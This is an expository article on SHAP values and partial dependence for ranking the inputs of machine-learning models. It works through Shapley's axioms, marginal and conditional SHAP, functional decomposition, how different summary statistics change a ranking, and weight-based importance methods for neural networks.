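# SHAP and partial dependence as ways of ranking a neural network's inputs

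## How the two methods score a model's inputs

SHAP and partial dependence are methods for measuring how much each input of a trained machine-learning model matters to its predictions. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides each prediction among the inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Partial dependence traces how the average prediction over a whole data set changes as one input changes. The statistician Jerome Friedman described partial dependence in 2001, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Analysts rank inputs by the average size of their SHAP shares or by how much their partial dependence curves vary. The two rankings often agree but sometimes differ. Because the methods share most of their arithmetic, analysts can usually explain why.

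A trained model can be treated as a function f that takes a row of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as a house's floor area, age and number of rooms, and returns a prediction f(x). Training fixes f, which can then be evaluated at any row, including rows that no data set contains. In a simple regression, the coefficients show the effect of each input. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, which spreads the effect of each input over many weights. Older importance measures for networks, such as the Garson and Olden algorithms, try to reconstruct that effect from the weights. SHAP in its general form and partial dependence only need to evaluate f, so they apply equally to networks, tree ensembles and any other predictive model.

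People rank inputs partly because a model can have too many to plot. A plot can rarely show how a prediction depends on more than two inputs, so Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, recommended measuring relevance first and then plotting the inputs near the top. One of Friedman's models predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from eleven other variables. The ranking, which used a measure specific to decision trees, put gallium and zirconium well ahead, and a plot of that pair then showed that the model hardly responds to either one when the other is at its lowest. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, also describe finding the influential inputs and then studying the shape of their effect. Lundberg and Lee add other motives: deciding whether to trust a prediction, seeing how to improve a model,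 and learning about the process behind the data. The last is harder to do with a ranking, because the ranking describes the model, and the model may have got the process wrong.

### Shapley's rule for sharing

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the sharing rule behind SHAP in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrated it with gloves. Each player owns either a right glove or a left one. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. In a three-player example, one player owns a right glove and the other two each own a left glove. Any group of players is a *coalition*, and the worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the money it can secure by itself. Here v(S) is one dollar if S holds the right glove and at least one left glove, and zero otherwise.

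The three players now enter a room in random order. Each player's *marginal contribution* is the amount by which their arrival raises the worth of the group in the room. The owner of the right glove adds a dollar unless they enter first, which happens one time in three, so their average contribution is 2/3 of a dollar. Each owner of a left glove adds a dollar only by entering second, immediately after the owner of the right glove, which happens one time in six, so their average is 1/6. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the dollar. A competitive market would drive the price of the surplus left gloves to zero, but Shapley's rule gives their owners a little for their bargaining power.

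For n players the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come in before i. With three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both.

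Other sharing rules are easy to invent. The reason for preferring this one is that it alone meets a short list of requirements, which Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, states as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the coalition of everybody.
- Symmetry: players who contribute identically get identical values.
- Additivity: a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's values in each.
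- Null player: somebody who never adds anything to any coalition gets zero.

Shapley originally listed three axioms, because his version of efficiency already covered the null player (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). Additivity has the weakest claim to being about fairness, and it isn't needed to single out the Shapley value. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaced it and the null-player axiom with one condition, strong monotonicity: if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's value must be at least as large in the first game. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

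### From players to inputs

Applied to a model, the rule treats the inputs as players and divides the prediction among them. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing Shapley values, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first doing this in 2010. Lundberg and Lee showed that several rival explanation methods shared a common form, and that the Shapley formula was the natural choice within it.

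An explanation of one prediction is the sum of a base value φ₀ and one number φᵢ for each input that is present. Six existing methods fit this description, among them LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a network's layers. Lundberg and Lee then imposed three properties. *Local accuracy* requires the base value and the inputs' numbers to add up to the prediction exactly. *Missingness* requires an absent input to get zero. *Consistency* is Young's monotonicity applied to models: if a model changes so that an input's marginal contribution grows or stays the same whichever other inputs are present, that input's number must not decrease. By their theorem, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three. When the base value is the average prediction, an input's *SHAP value* is the share of the difference between one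 prediction and the average that the formula assigns to that input.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also reports tests of the Shapley rule on people. In one, thirty participants divided up a sickness score that was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley share is the average of the two, 1, and by symmetry so is cough's. The participants' answers matched SHAP much better than they matched LIME or DeepLIFT, and so did those in a similar test with a shared cash prize. This is modest support for assigning credit by averaging over orders, but it has no bearing on whether averages of many such shares rank inputs well.

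### What stands in for an unknown input

The Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition, which here means a prediction from every subset of the inputs. But a network built for ten inputs cannot make a prediction from only four of them. An older method, Shapley regression values, trains a separate model on each subset. Ten inputs require 1,024 models, and the resulting scores describe all of those models together, not just the one being studied.

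SHAP keeps the same model and averages over the unknown inputs. It can average in two ways, and the choice matters enough that people now treat them as different methods. S denotes the set of known inputs, and x denotes the row being explained.

*Marginal SHAP* uses v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The method holds the known inputs at their values in x, copies the unknown ones from a row of *background data* (usually a sample of the training set), queries the model, and averages the output over the background rows. The known values don't affect which rows supply the rest.

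*Conditional SHAP* uses v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], where the unknown inputs follow their distribution among cases that share the known values.

Suppose a model prices houses and the only known input is that a house has six bedrooms. Marginal SHAP fills in the floor area from any house, including one-room flats, so it may evaluate the model on a six-bedroom house the size of a studio. This is *off-data evaluation*, querying the model at combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur in the data. Conditional SHAP fills in the floor area only from houses with six bedrooms. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but it requires estimating a conditional distribution for every subset of inputs, and it can attribute some of the effect of floor area to the number of bedrooms. The two methods give the same average prediction when the inputs are independent, but can give different ones when the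 inputs are correlated.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but their general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, assumes that inputs are independent to make the computation feasible, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. Users therefore got numbers that didn't match the paper's definition. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the numbers were right and the definition wrong. In their view, dropping an input means intervening on the model's inputs, and the marginal average describes the result of an intervention, whereas conditioning mixes in what the known inputs predict about the others. For this reason the literature often calls the marginal average "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". The *shapr* paper takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that marginal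 values can mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other, because the model's output at implausible combinations of inputs has little practical relevance.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal SHAP values are faithful to the model and conditional values to the data. They found that credit-risk modelling and biological discovery called for different choices between the two. That seems right, but marginal SHAP is the natural one to compare with partial dependence, because both fill in unknown inputs in exactly the same way.

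### A model small enough to work by hand

An example model, f = 2a + b + 4ab, has two independent inputs, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its predictions for (a, b) are 0 at (0,0), 1 at (0,1), 2 at (1,0) and 7 at (1,1), and they average 2.5.

To explain the prediction of 7 at (1,1), start with the worth of each coalition. With nothing known it is the average, 2.5. With only a known, b is still a coin flip, so the worth is the average of 2 and 7, or 4.5. With only b known it is the average of 1 and 7, or 4. With both known it is 7. Two orders are possible:

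- a first, then b: a adds 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, and b adds 7 − 4.5 = 2.5.
- b first, then a: b adds 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and a adds 7 − 4 = 3.

Averaging over the orders gives SHAP values of 2.5 for a and 2 for b. They sum to 4.5, the difference between the prediction of 7 and the average prediction, as local accuracy requires.

The averaging matters because b would get the larger share if a always came first. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry off their list of properties because they considered it redundant, but a rule that always adds a before b satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency as their paper words them. Hart had already pointed out in a survey that other solutions, such as the "weighted" Shapley values, are possible without symmetry. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness claim holds if symmetry is added back, and nobody computing SHAP values in practice omits it.

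*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that marginal SHAP values equal the average of the Shapley values computed against each background row separately. Against the row (0,0), a gets 4 and b gets 3. Against (0,1), a gets the whole difference of 6 because only a differs. Against (1,0), b likewise gets the whole difference of 5, and against (1,1) both get 0. The averages are (4 + 6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.5 for a and (3 + 0 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2 for b, the same values as before. Every SHAP value is an average of comparisons with particular other cases, so changing the background data can change it. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and each needs one query per background row, so for all but small networks people sample coalitions or exploit the layer structure.

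### Partial dependence

The *partial dependence curve* of an input is the model's average prediction when that input sits at each value in turn and the others keep the values they have in the data. Greenwell and colleagues set out the computation for an input x₁ like this:

1. Take one value of x₁ that occurs in the data.
2. Copy the training data and overwrite x₁ with this value in every row.
3. Run the model on the altered copy.
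4. Average the predictions. The average is the height of the curve at this value.
5. Repeat for the next value of x₁.

Computing partial dependence for an input with k distinct values takes k passes through the data. For large data sets, one suggestion is to use a few quantiles, such as the deciles, instead of every value.

In the example, setting a to 0 in all rows gives predictions of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and setting it to 1 gives 2 and 7, which average 4.5. So the curve for a runs from 0.5 to 4.5. The curve for b runs from 1 (the average of 0 and 2) to 4 (the average of 1 and 7). The values 4.5 and 4 are also the worths of the coalitions {a} and {b} at (1,1), because an input's partial dependence curve always equals the marginal worth of the coalition that contains only that input.

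Friedman had considered the conditional alternative in 2001 and decided against it. He pointed out that an average over rows with the same x₁ reflects the model's dependence on x₁ together with the effects of whatever inputs are associated with x₁ in the data. If the model is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of the remaining inputs, the partial dependence curve recovers the function of x₁, up to a constant, however the inputs are related. The conditional average generally fails to recover it unless the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues made a similar argument about SHAP eighteen years later.

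Friedman also noted that a partial dependence curve completely describes an input's role when the model adds that input's effect to the combined effect of the other inputs, or multiplies the two. The further the model is from both of these forms, the more a single averaged curve leaves out.

### Two scores for ranking

A SHAP value belongs to one prediction, so ranking inputs takes one more step. The usual one is to compute SHAP values for every row in a data set and average their absolute sizes:

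global SHAP score of input i = mean of |φᵢ(x)| over the rows x.

Without the absolute values, positive and negative shares would largely cancel. In the example, the SHAP values for a at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are −1.5, −2.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which average to zero, while their absolute values average 2. For b, the values at the same points are −1, 1, −2 and 2, and their absolute values average 1.5. These averages of absolute values are the *global SHAP scores*.

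Partial dependence produces a curve for each input, so ranking the inputs requires a number that summarises each curve. Greenwell and colleagues observed that the curves of unimportant inputs tend to be flat and proposed scoring each input by how far its curve is from flat. Their default measure is the standard deviation of the curve's heights. The curve for a takes the values 0.5 and 4.5, each 2 away from their mean, and the curve for b takes 1 and 4, each 1.5 away. The *partial dependence scores* are therefore 2 for a and 1.5 for b, the same as the SHAP scores.

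The scores match exactly partly because the example is so simple: the mean absolute size and the standard deviation are different measures of spread, but they are equal here because each curve has only two heights, equally common. The match also depends on the formula for the standard deviation. Greenwell and colleagues divide by k − 1 under the square root, the convention for samples, which would give 2.83 and 2.12 instead of 2 and 1.5. The ratio between the scores would be the same, so the ranking would not change.

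Two other details of the partial dependence formula can change a ranking. The formula counts each distinct value of an input once, so an input that equals 1 in one row out of a hundred scores as if it were 1 in half the rows. Weighting by frequency would cut its score to about a fifth. For categorical inputs, the formula uses the range of the curve divided by four instead of the standard deviation. A 0/1 input could be treated as either categorical or numeric. If an analyst labelled input a categorical and input b numeric, a would score 4/4 = 1 and b would score 2.12, reversing their ranking without any change to the model. Anyone comparing published partial dependence rankings should check which convention each one used.

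### How SHAP and partial dependence fit together

The link between the methods comes from splitting the model into pieces. Fix a row x and the marginal worths v(S), and build one component f_T for every set of inputs T, starting from the smallest:

- f_∅ = v(∅), the average prediction;
- f_a = v({a}) − f_∅, which involves a alone;
- f_b = v({b}) − f_∅, which involves b alone;
- f_ab = v({a,b}) − f_a − f_b − f_∅, whatever the pair does beyond that.

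With more inputs, each component is still the worth v of its set minus the components of all the smaller sets inside it. The worth of the full set is the prediction f(x), so all the components add up to f(x). Statisticians call this a *functional decomposition*.

Because v({a}) is the height of the partial dependence curve, f_a is that curve minus the average prediction, or the centred partial dependence curve. This is the *main effect* of a, the part of the output that depends on a alone. The components for two or more inputs are the *interactions*, the parts that depend on several inputs jointly and are not sums of main effects. The centred curve has a mean of zero when the inputs are independent, but it may not when they are correlated, because the original curve's mean can then differ from the average prediction. In that case, the algebra requires subtracting the average prediction, not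 the curve's mean. The partial dependence score is the same whichever is subtracted, because shifting a curve by a constant doesn't change its standard deviation.

The decomposition of the example is

f = 2.5 + 4(a − ½) + 3(b − ½) + 4(a − ½)(b − ½).

This is the same function as 2a + b + 4ab with the terms sorted differently. In the original formula, a appears to have an effect of 2 by itself, but raising a from 0 to 1 also adds 2 on average through the product 4ab when b is a coin flip, and the decomposition includes this in a's term. A function can be sorted into such terms in infinitely many ways, so choosing one requires a rule. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, state the constraint that produces this sorting and prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies it.

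It remains to pass the components through the Shapley formula, and the axioms do all the work. Think of each component f_T as a small game of its own, in which a coalition wins f_T if it contains every member of T and nothing otherwise. An input outside T never adds anything to this game and gets zero, by the null-player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, since the win needs all of them, so by symmetry they get equal values. By efficiency those values sum to f_T, which makes each one f_T divided by the number of inputs in T. The full game, measured from the average prediction, is the sum of these small games, and additivity says that an input's value in the full game is the sum of its values in the small ones. Hence

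φᵢ(x) = fᵢ(xᵢ) + ½ Σ (two-way interactions containing i) + ⅓ Σ (three-way interactions containing i) + … + (1/n) (the n-way interaction).

An input's marginal SHAP value equals its centred partial dependence curve at the input's value, plus an equal share of every interaction the input takes part in. This holds for any distribution of the inputs. Gevaert and Saeys (2022) prove this briefly from the Shapley axioms in *PDD-SHAP*. The idea is much older than its use on models. Young credits Shapley with observing that every game is a sum of primitive games, and several groups working on SHAP have since rediscovered the formula.

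| a | b | Prediction | Main effect of a | Main effect of b | Interaction | SHAP value of a | SHAP value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | +1.5 | −1 | −2.5 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 | −1.5 | −1 | +1.5 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | +2.5 | +2 |

In every row of the table, each SHAP value is the main effect plus half the interaction.

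In an *additive model*, one whose output is a constant plus a separate function of each input, all the interactions are zero and every marginal SHAP value lies on the centred partial dependence curve. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove this for any dependence among the inputs in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. They also checked it on an additive model of travel data, where the Kernel SHAP estimates fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. Apart from estimation error, interactions are the only cause of vertical scatter in a plot of SHAP values against an input, where the same input value has different SHAP values, because no other term in the formula depends on the other inputs.

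The formula also explains why the scores match. When the inputs are independent, an interaction averages to zero over the other inputs at any fixed value of a, so the SHAP values of a at that value average to its main effect. The average of their sizes can exceed the size of the main effect only if some of them have the opposite sign. In the example, each input's share of the interaction is ±0.5, which is too small to reverse the sign of a main effect of ±2 or ±1.5. The additions and subtractions therefore cancel, and the mean absolute value is the same as it would be without the interaction. The root mean square would be affected, giving 2.06 for a and 1.58 for b.

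Within a single prediction, an input's main effect and its share of an interaction can cancel completely. Hiabu and colleagues use the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. For uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and variance one, the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂, which is zero whenever x₂ = −1, even when the main effect of x₁ is large. They suggest scoring each input by adding the absolute values of its main effect and each of its interaction shares, so that nothing cancels. In the two-input example, a then scores 2.5 and b scores 2, the same order as before but with a ratio closer to 1.

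Bordt and von Luxburg show that conditional SHAP follows a formula of the same form, but with different components. The component for a alone is the average prediction among cases with the same value of a, minus the overall average. When the inputs are dependent, this differs from the partial dependence curve, so only marginal SHAP is directly tied to partial dependence.

How much the two methods can differ on a given model therefore depends largely on the size of its interactions, which varies widely. Gevaert and Saeys trained gradient-boosted trees on five data sets and rebuilt the SHAP values from main effects and low-order interactions alone. On most of the data sets, main effects and pairwise interactions were enough to reach an R² of about 0.9 or more against SHAP values they had estimated by sampling, and they reproduced the ordering of the inputs even more closely. On an abalone data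 set, including interactions among three or more inputs improved the match further. Bordt and von Luxburg, however, found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions of very high order. In a model like that, much of each SHAP value is the input's share of interaction effects that no single-input curve shows.

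## A linear model, where the two rankings agree

In a linear model the formula shows the effect of each input, so it is easy to check both rankings by hand. Greenwell and colleagues used one to illustrate the partial dependence score. They simulated 1,000 rows of

Y = 1 + 3X₁ − 5X₂ + noise,

where X₁ and X₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A linear model fitted to such data recovers the formula almost exactly, so f = 1 + 3x₁ − 5x₂ can stand for the model. Its average prediction is 1 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0.

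Adding X₁ changes the worth by 3(x₁ − ½) whether it is added before or after X₂, so this is its SHAP value. Likewise, the SHAP value of X₂ is −5(x₂ − ½). In a row with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the prediction is 2.7, of which X₁ contributes 1.2 and X₂ contributes 1.5.

The partial dependence curve of X₁ is 3x₁ − 1.5, the same expression as its SHAP value. The curve is already centred because the average prediction is zero. The curve of X₂ is 2.5 − 5x₂, which also matches its SHAP value.

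Both methods reduce each input's curve to one score. A uniform input lies ¼ from its mean on average, so the global SHAP scores are 3 × ¼ = 0.75 and 5 × ¼ = 1.25. The input's standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.289, so the partial dependence scores are 0.87 and 1.44. Both methods rank X₂ first, with a score 5/3 that of X₁.

Greenwell and colleagues report simulated scores of 1.48 for X₁ and 0.90 for X₂. These labels appear to be swapped, because in the same passage they describe X₂ as the more influential input, with a score 1.65 times that of X₁. If so, the scores are about 3% above the exact values, possibly because of the grid. The sample standard deviation of 51 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 is 0.297, also 3% above 0.289.

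Each score is the size of an input's coefficient multiplied by a measure of how widely the input varies. An input with a small coefficient can therefore outrank one with a large coefficient if it varies more. Converting a floor area from square metres to square feet divides its coefficient and multiplies its values by the same factor, so neither score changes.

Greenwell and colleagues also connect their score to the t-statistic, a common importance measure for linear models that divides the coefficient by its standard error. They say the two are equivalent when the inputs are independent and uniform over the same range, and the documentation for Seldon's *PartialDependenceVariance*, another implementation, repeats the derivation. The inputs don't need to be uniform for the rankings to agree. With independent inputs, the t-statistic is roughly the coefficient times the input's standard deviation,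 times a factor common to all inputs, so the order is the same for any distribution if the partial dependence score uses the standard deviation over the rows. The common factor grows with the number of rows and shrinks with the noise. In the simulated data, the t-statistics are about 2,700 and 4,600, and their size mainly reflects how precisely the coefficients are estimated rather than how much the inputs move the predictions.

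### Curves that are not straight

SHAP values match the centred partial dependence curves in every additive model, even when the curves aren't straight. For example, f = 3x₁² + x₂, with both inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1, has SHAP values of 3x₁² − 1 and x₂. The global SHAP scores are 0.77 and 0.50, and the partial dependence scores are 0.89 and 0.58. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *$\phi$-Table*, use a model of this form to separate importance from direction. The best straight-line fit gives x₁ a coefficient of zero because its effect is symmetric around zero, yet SHAP ranks x₁ first. Partial dependence does too, because the U-shaped curve for x₁ is far from flat.

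An input can also enter additively in a model whose other inputs interact. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves that the SHAP values of such an input differ from its partial dependence curve only by a constant. The proof covers boosted trees, which sum many small decision trees. Mayer illustrates it with two models of claim costs fitted to 82,017 synthetic workers' compensation records. The first used trees with a single split, which cannot represent interactions, and all the plotted SHAP values ran parallel to the partial dependence curves. The second let most inputs interact but kept the accident date and the worker's sex additive. Only the SHAP values of those two still ran parallel to their curves, while those of the other inputs showed vertical scatter.

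Mayer's models were additive in the logarithm of the expected cost, and the match holds on that scale. In the first model, being female adds 0.32 to the log, which multiplies the expected cost by about 1.38. In dollars, that increase is larger for an expensive claim than for a cheap one, so on the dollar scale sex interacts with every other input that affects the expected cost.

Logistic regression has the same property, because it is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares global SHAP scores for these two outputs and finds that the relative importance of the inputs can differ. The difference disappears when the log-odds vary little, because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is nearly straight over a small range. It is therefore worth checking that SHAP and partial dependence rankings are computed for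 the same output before comparing them.

### The same curve, summarised in two ways

Even in an additive model the two rankings can disagree, because the usual scores summarise the curves with different statistics. Suppose f = A + 3B, with independent inputs. A is uniform between −1 and 1, and B is 1 in 5% of rows and 0 in the rest. The term 3B averages 0.15, so B's SHAP value is 2.85 in the rows where B is 1 and −0.15 in the rest.

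The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.50 for A and 0.05 × 2.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.29 for B, so A comes first. The standard deviation over the rows is 0.58 for A and 0.65 for B, so B comes first. The two methods give identical curves for this model. The order changes because the standard deviation squares each deviation before averaging, which gives the few large ones more weight.

An input's mean absolute deviation is at most its standard deviation, and the ratio of the first to the second depends on the shape of the input's distribution. The ratio is 0.87 for a uniform input and 0.44 for B. This didn't affect the linear model's rankings because both of its inputs were uniform. When B is 1 in under half of rows, the two statistics disagree only if that share is between about 3.9% and 9.2%. Below that range both put A first, and above it both put B first.

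I think of neither statistic as the correct one in general.

The mean absolute value measures how far an input typically moves a prediction. In an additive model with independent inputs, the squared standard deviations add up to the variance of the predictions. Here the variance is 0.33 + 0.43 = 0.76, and B accounts for 56% of it.

SHAP values can also be squared before they are averaged. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, describe the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value as the two most common global summaries. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for inferring differences between causal networks, uses the square root of the mean square. Its stated reason is that in a linear model with independent inputs scaled to unit variance, this gives the absolute value of the coefficient. The root mean square SHAP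 values for A and B are 0.58 and 0.65, exactly the standard deviations of the curves, so the two rankings agree.

Software often uses a different statistic for each method. R-universe's *Variable importance plots*, an introduction to the R package vip, scores the inputs of one decision tree by standard deviation for partial dependence and by mean absolute value for SHAP. Both methods rank the inputs in the same order, but the ratio of the SHAP score to the partial dependence score ranges from about 0.75 to 1.02, so two inputs with close scores could easily have swapped ranks.

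### Grids and categories

B's standard deviation of 0.65 is calculated over every row. Greenwell and colleagues' formula ignores how common each value of an input is, so for B it takes the sample standard deviation of two partial dependence values that are 3 apart, which is 2.12. A has hundreds of distinct values spread evenly over its range, so its score stays at 0.58. B's score is now nearly four times A's.

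If the analyst declares B categorical, the formula divides the range of the curve by four, which gives 0.75. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains the divisor by the normal distribution, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so the range covers roughly four standard deviations. According to the chapter, the rule will probably underestimate the spread. For an input with two values, whether it does depends on how common each value is. When they are equally common, the true standard deviation is half the range, twice what the rule gives. When one value occurs in fewer than about 6.7% of rows, as with B, the rule overestimates the standard deviation.

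| Statistic | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value over the rows | 0.50 | 0.29 | A |
| Standard deviation over the rows | 0.58 | 0.65 | B |
| Standard deviation over distinct values | 0.58 | 2.12 | B |
| Range divided by four for B | 0.58 | 0.75 | B |
| Median absolute deviation over the rows | 0.50 | 0 | A |
| Median absolute deviation over distinct values | 0.50 | 1.50 | B |

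The last two rows use the median distance from the median, which Greenwell and colleagues suggest as protection against outliers. The manual page for *vi_firm*, the vip function that computes partial dependence scores, includes an example with it. Computed over the data rows, this statistic gives B a score of zero, because more than half of those rows have the same value of B. Because it resists outliers, it also gives little or no weight to an input that matters only in rare cases.

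For inputs with many values, the spacing of the grid also affects the partial dependence score. Seldon's software can replace the distinct values with equally spaced points, which saves time but gives sparse regions as much weight as crowded ones. Suppose an input has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most values are small and a few are large, and the model adds it to the prediction. The standard deviation over the rows is about 1. In 1,000 rows the largest value is typically around 7.5, and equally spaced points from 0 to 7.5 have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The software can also cut off the extreme percentiles, which would lower the score.

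Ignoring how common each value is can make sense. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* separates an input's *impact*, the average height of its curve with every distinct value counted once, from its *importance*, which weights the values by frequency. In its example of bulldozers sold at auction, a dealer may want to know how the price keeps falling with age, including at ages that are rare in the data, whereas somebody choosing inputs for a predictive model cares mostly about common ages. In tests on several data sets, the two measures selected inputs about equally well.

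### Four statistics on the same SHAP values

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, a study from Microsoft Research, changed the statistic on real data while keeping the model and its SHAP values fixed. One model used the Adult data set, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES, a health survey with follow-up, to predict the risk of death. Okeson and colleagues ranked the inputs of each model by four statistics:

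- the mean absolute SHAP value;
- the range, from the lowest SHAP value to the highest;
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th;
- the share of rows in which the input is among the three with the largest absolute SHAP values.

In the Adult model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, scoring 0.73 against 0.43 for hours worked per week, but it was among the top three inputs for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. This real data follows the same pattern as A and B, except that capital gain's rare effects are large enough to rank it higher even by mean absolute value.

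In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count ranked highly by typical range. Okeson and colleagues suggest that outliers may explain the red cell result. The typical range can also mislead, since an input like B that equaled 1 in 4% of rows would have a typical range of zero, however large its effect.

The second half of the study tested whether people benefit from seeing several rankings. In preliminary interviews, all ten machine-learning developers said they used the mean absolute ranking in their work, and some already knew that it can miss rare but strong effects. Seven of them returned for the main study. Each looked at one of the two models, first with the usual ranking and then with all four, and described what the model had learned, how to explain it to a non-specialist and how to start debugging it.

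Five of the seven participants investigated where the rankings disagreed. One found that outliers were raising capital gain's position in the mean absolute ranking. Another followed up the top-three ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an unrealistic reading that probably means missing or mistyped entries. Three also looked for inputs that ranked highly on several lists, and trusted those more. As Okeson and colleagues had hoped, participants became less sure of their first descriptions of the model, though one was left unsure which ranking to trust.

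The evidence from the interviews is thin. The seven participants were all experienced with these tools, and each session lasted about an hour. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the added caution may have come from taking a second look at the same model. The participants' main objection was time. One said that under the usual pressure in industry, it would be easy to skip the extra rankings.

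## A small neural network trained on a known formula

A neural network's weights don't reveal a ranking as directly as a linear model's coefficients do, but an analyst can still check one by generating the training data from a known formula. A network that fits such data well must behave much like the formula. Greenwell and colleagues did this with a test problem that Friedman devised for regression methods:

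Y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise.

The ten inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the formula ignores x₆ to x₁₀. It combines two linear effects, a U-shaped effect and one interaction, between x₁ and x₂. Researchers still use the formula. For example, *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) uses it to test a way of training networks so that their partial dependence curves follow a shape chosen in advance.

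Greenwell and colleagues simulated 500 rows with noise of standard deviation 1 and fitted a network with one hidden layer of eight units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the ten inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function. The output is a weighted sum of the eight results. Including the constant added to each sum, the network has 97 adjustable numbers. The researchers chose the number of units and the strength of a penalty on large weights by five-fold cross-validation, which tests each candidate network on rows held out of its training.

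The cross-validated R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for, was 0.94. The formula itself would reach only 0.96, because its values have a variance of 23.8 and the noise adds 1. An R² of 0.94 leaves a mean squared error of about 1.5, of which 1 is noise. The remaining 0.5 comes from the network's departure from the formula, which is typically about 0.7, compared with a standard deviation of 4.9 for the formula's values.

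### Two methods that read the weights

Garson's and Olden's algorithms score a network's inputs from its weights. For each hidden unit, Garson's algorithm divides the absolute value of each input weight by the sum of the absolute values of all the unit's input weights, then multiplies the result by the absolute value of the unit's output weight. An input's score is the sum of its results over all hidden units. Olden's algorithm multiplies the signed weight from an input to a hidden unit by the signed weight from that unit to the output, and adds up these products over all hidden units.

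Neither Garson's nor Olden's algorithm ranked all the real inputs above the irrelevant ones. Garson's ranked the irrelevant x₈ above x₅, and Olden's ranked the irrelevant x₁₀ above x₂, one of the two inputs in the sine term. The partial dependence scores ranked all five real inputs highest. Greenwell and colleagues also used partial dependence to measure the interaction between every pair of inputs, and the one between x₁ and x₂ stood out clearly.

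Two tiny networks show how the weights can mislead. In one, two hidden units are identical, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. The inputs therefore have no effect, but Garson's algorithm ignores the signs of the weights and still assigns them importance. Olden's algorithm correctly gives zero. In the other network, one unit returns x − 0.5 when that is positive and zero otherwise, a second unit does the same for 0.5 − x, and the output adds the two, giving the V-shaped function |x − 0.5|. Olden's products are +1 and −1, so x scores zero although the output depends on it everywhere. *Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2020), an article about the vip package in The R Journal, reports that Olden's algorithm has outperformed Garson's in various simulations, but the x₁₀ result shows that it can still fail badly on an accurate network.

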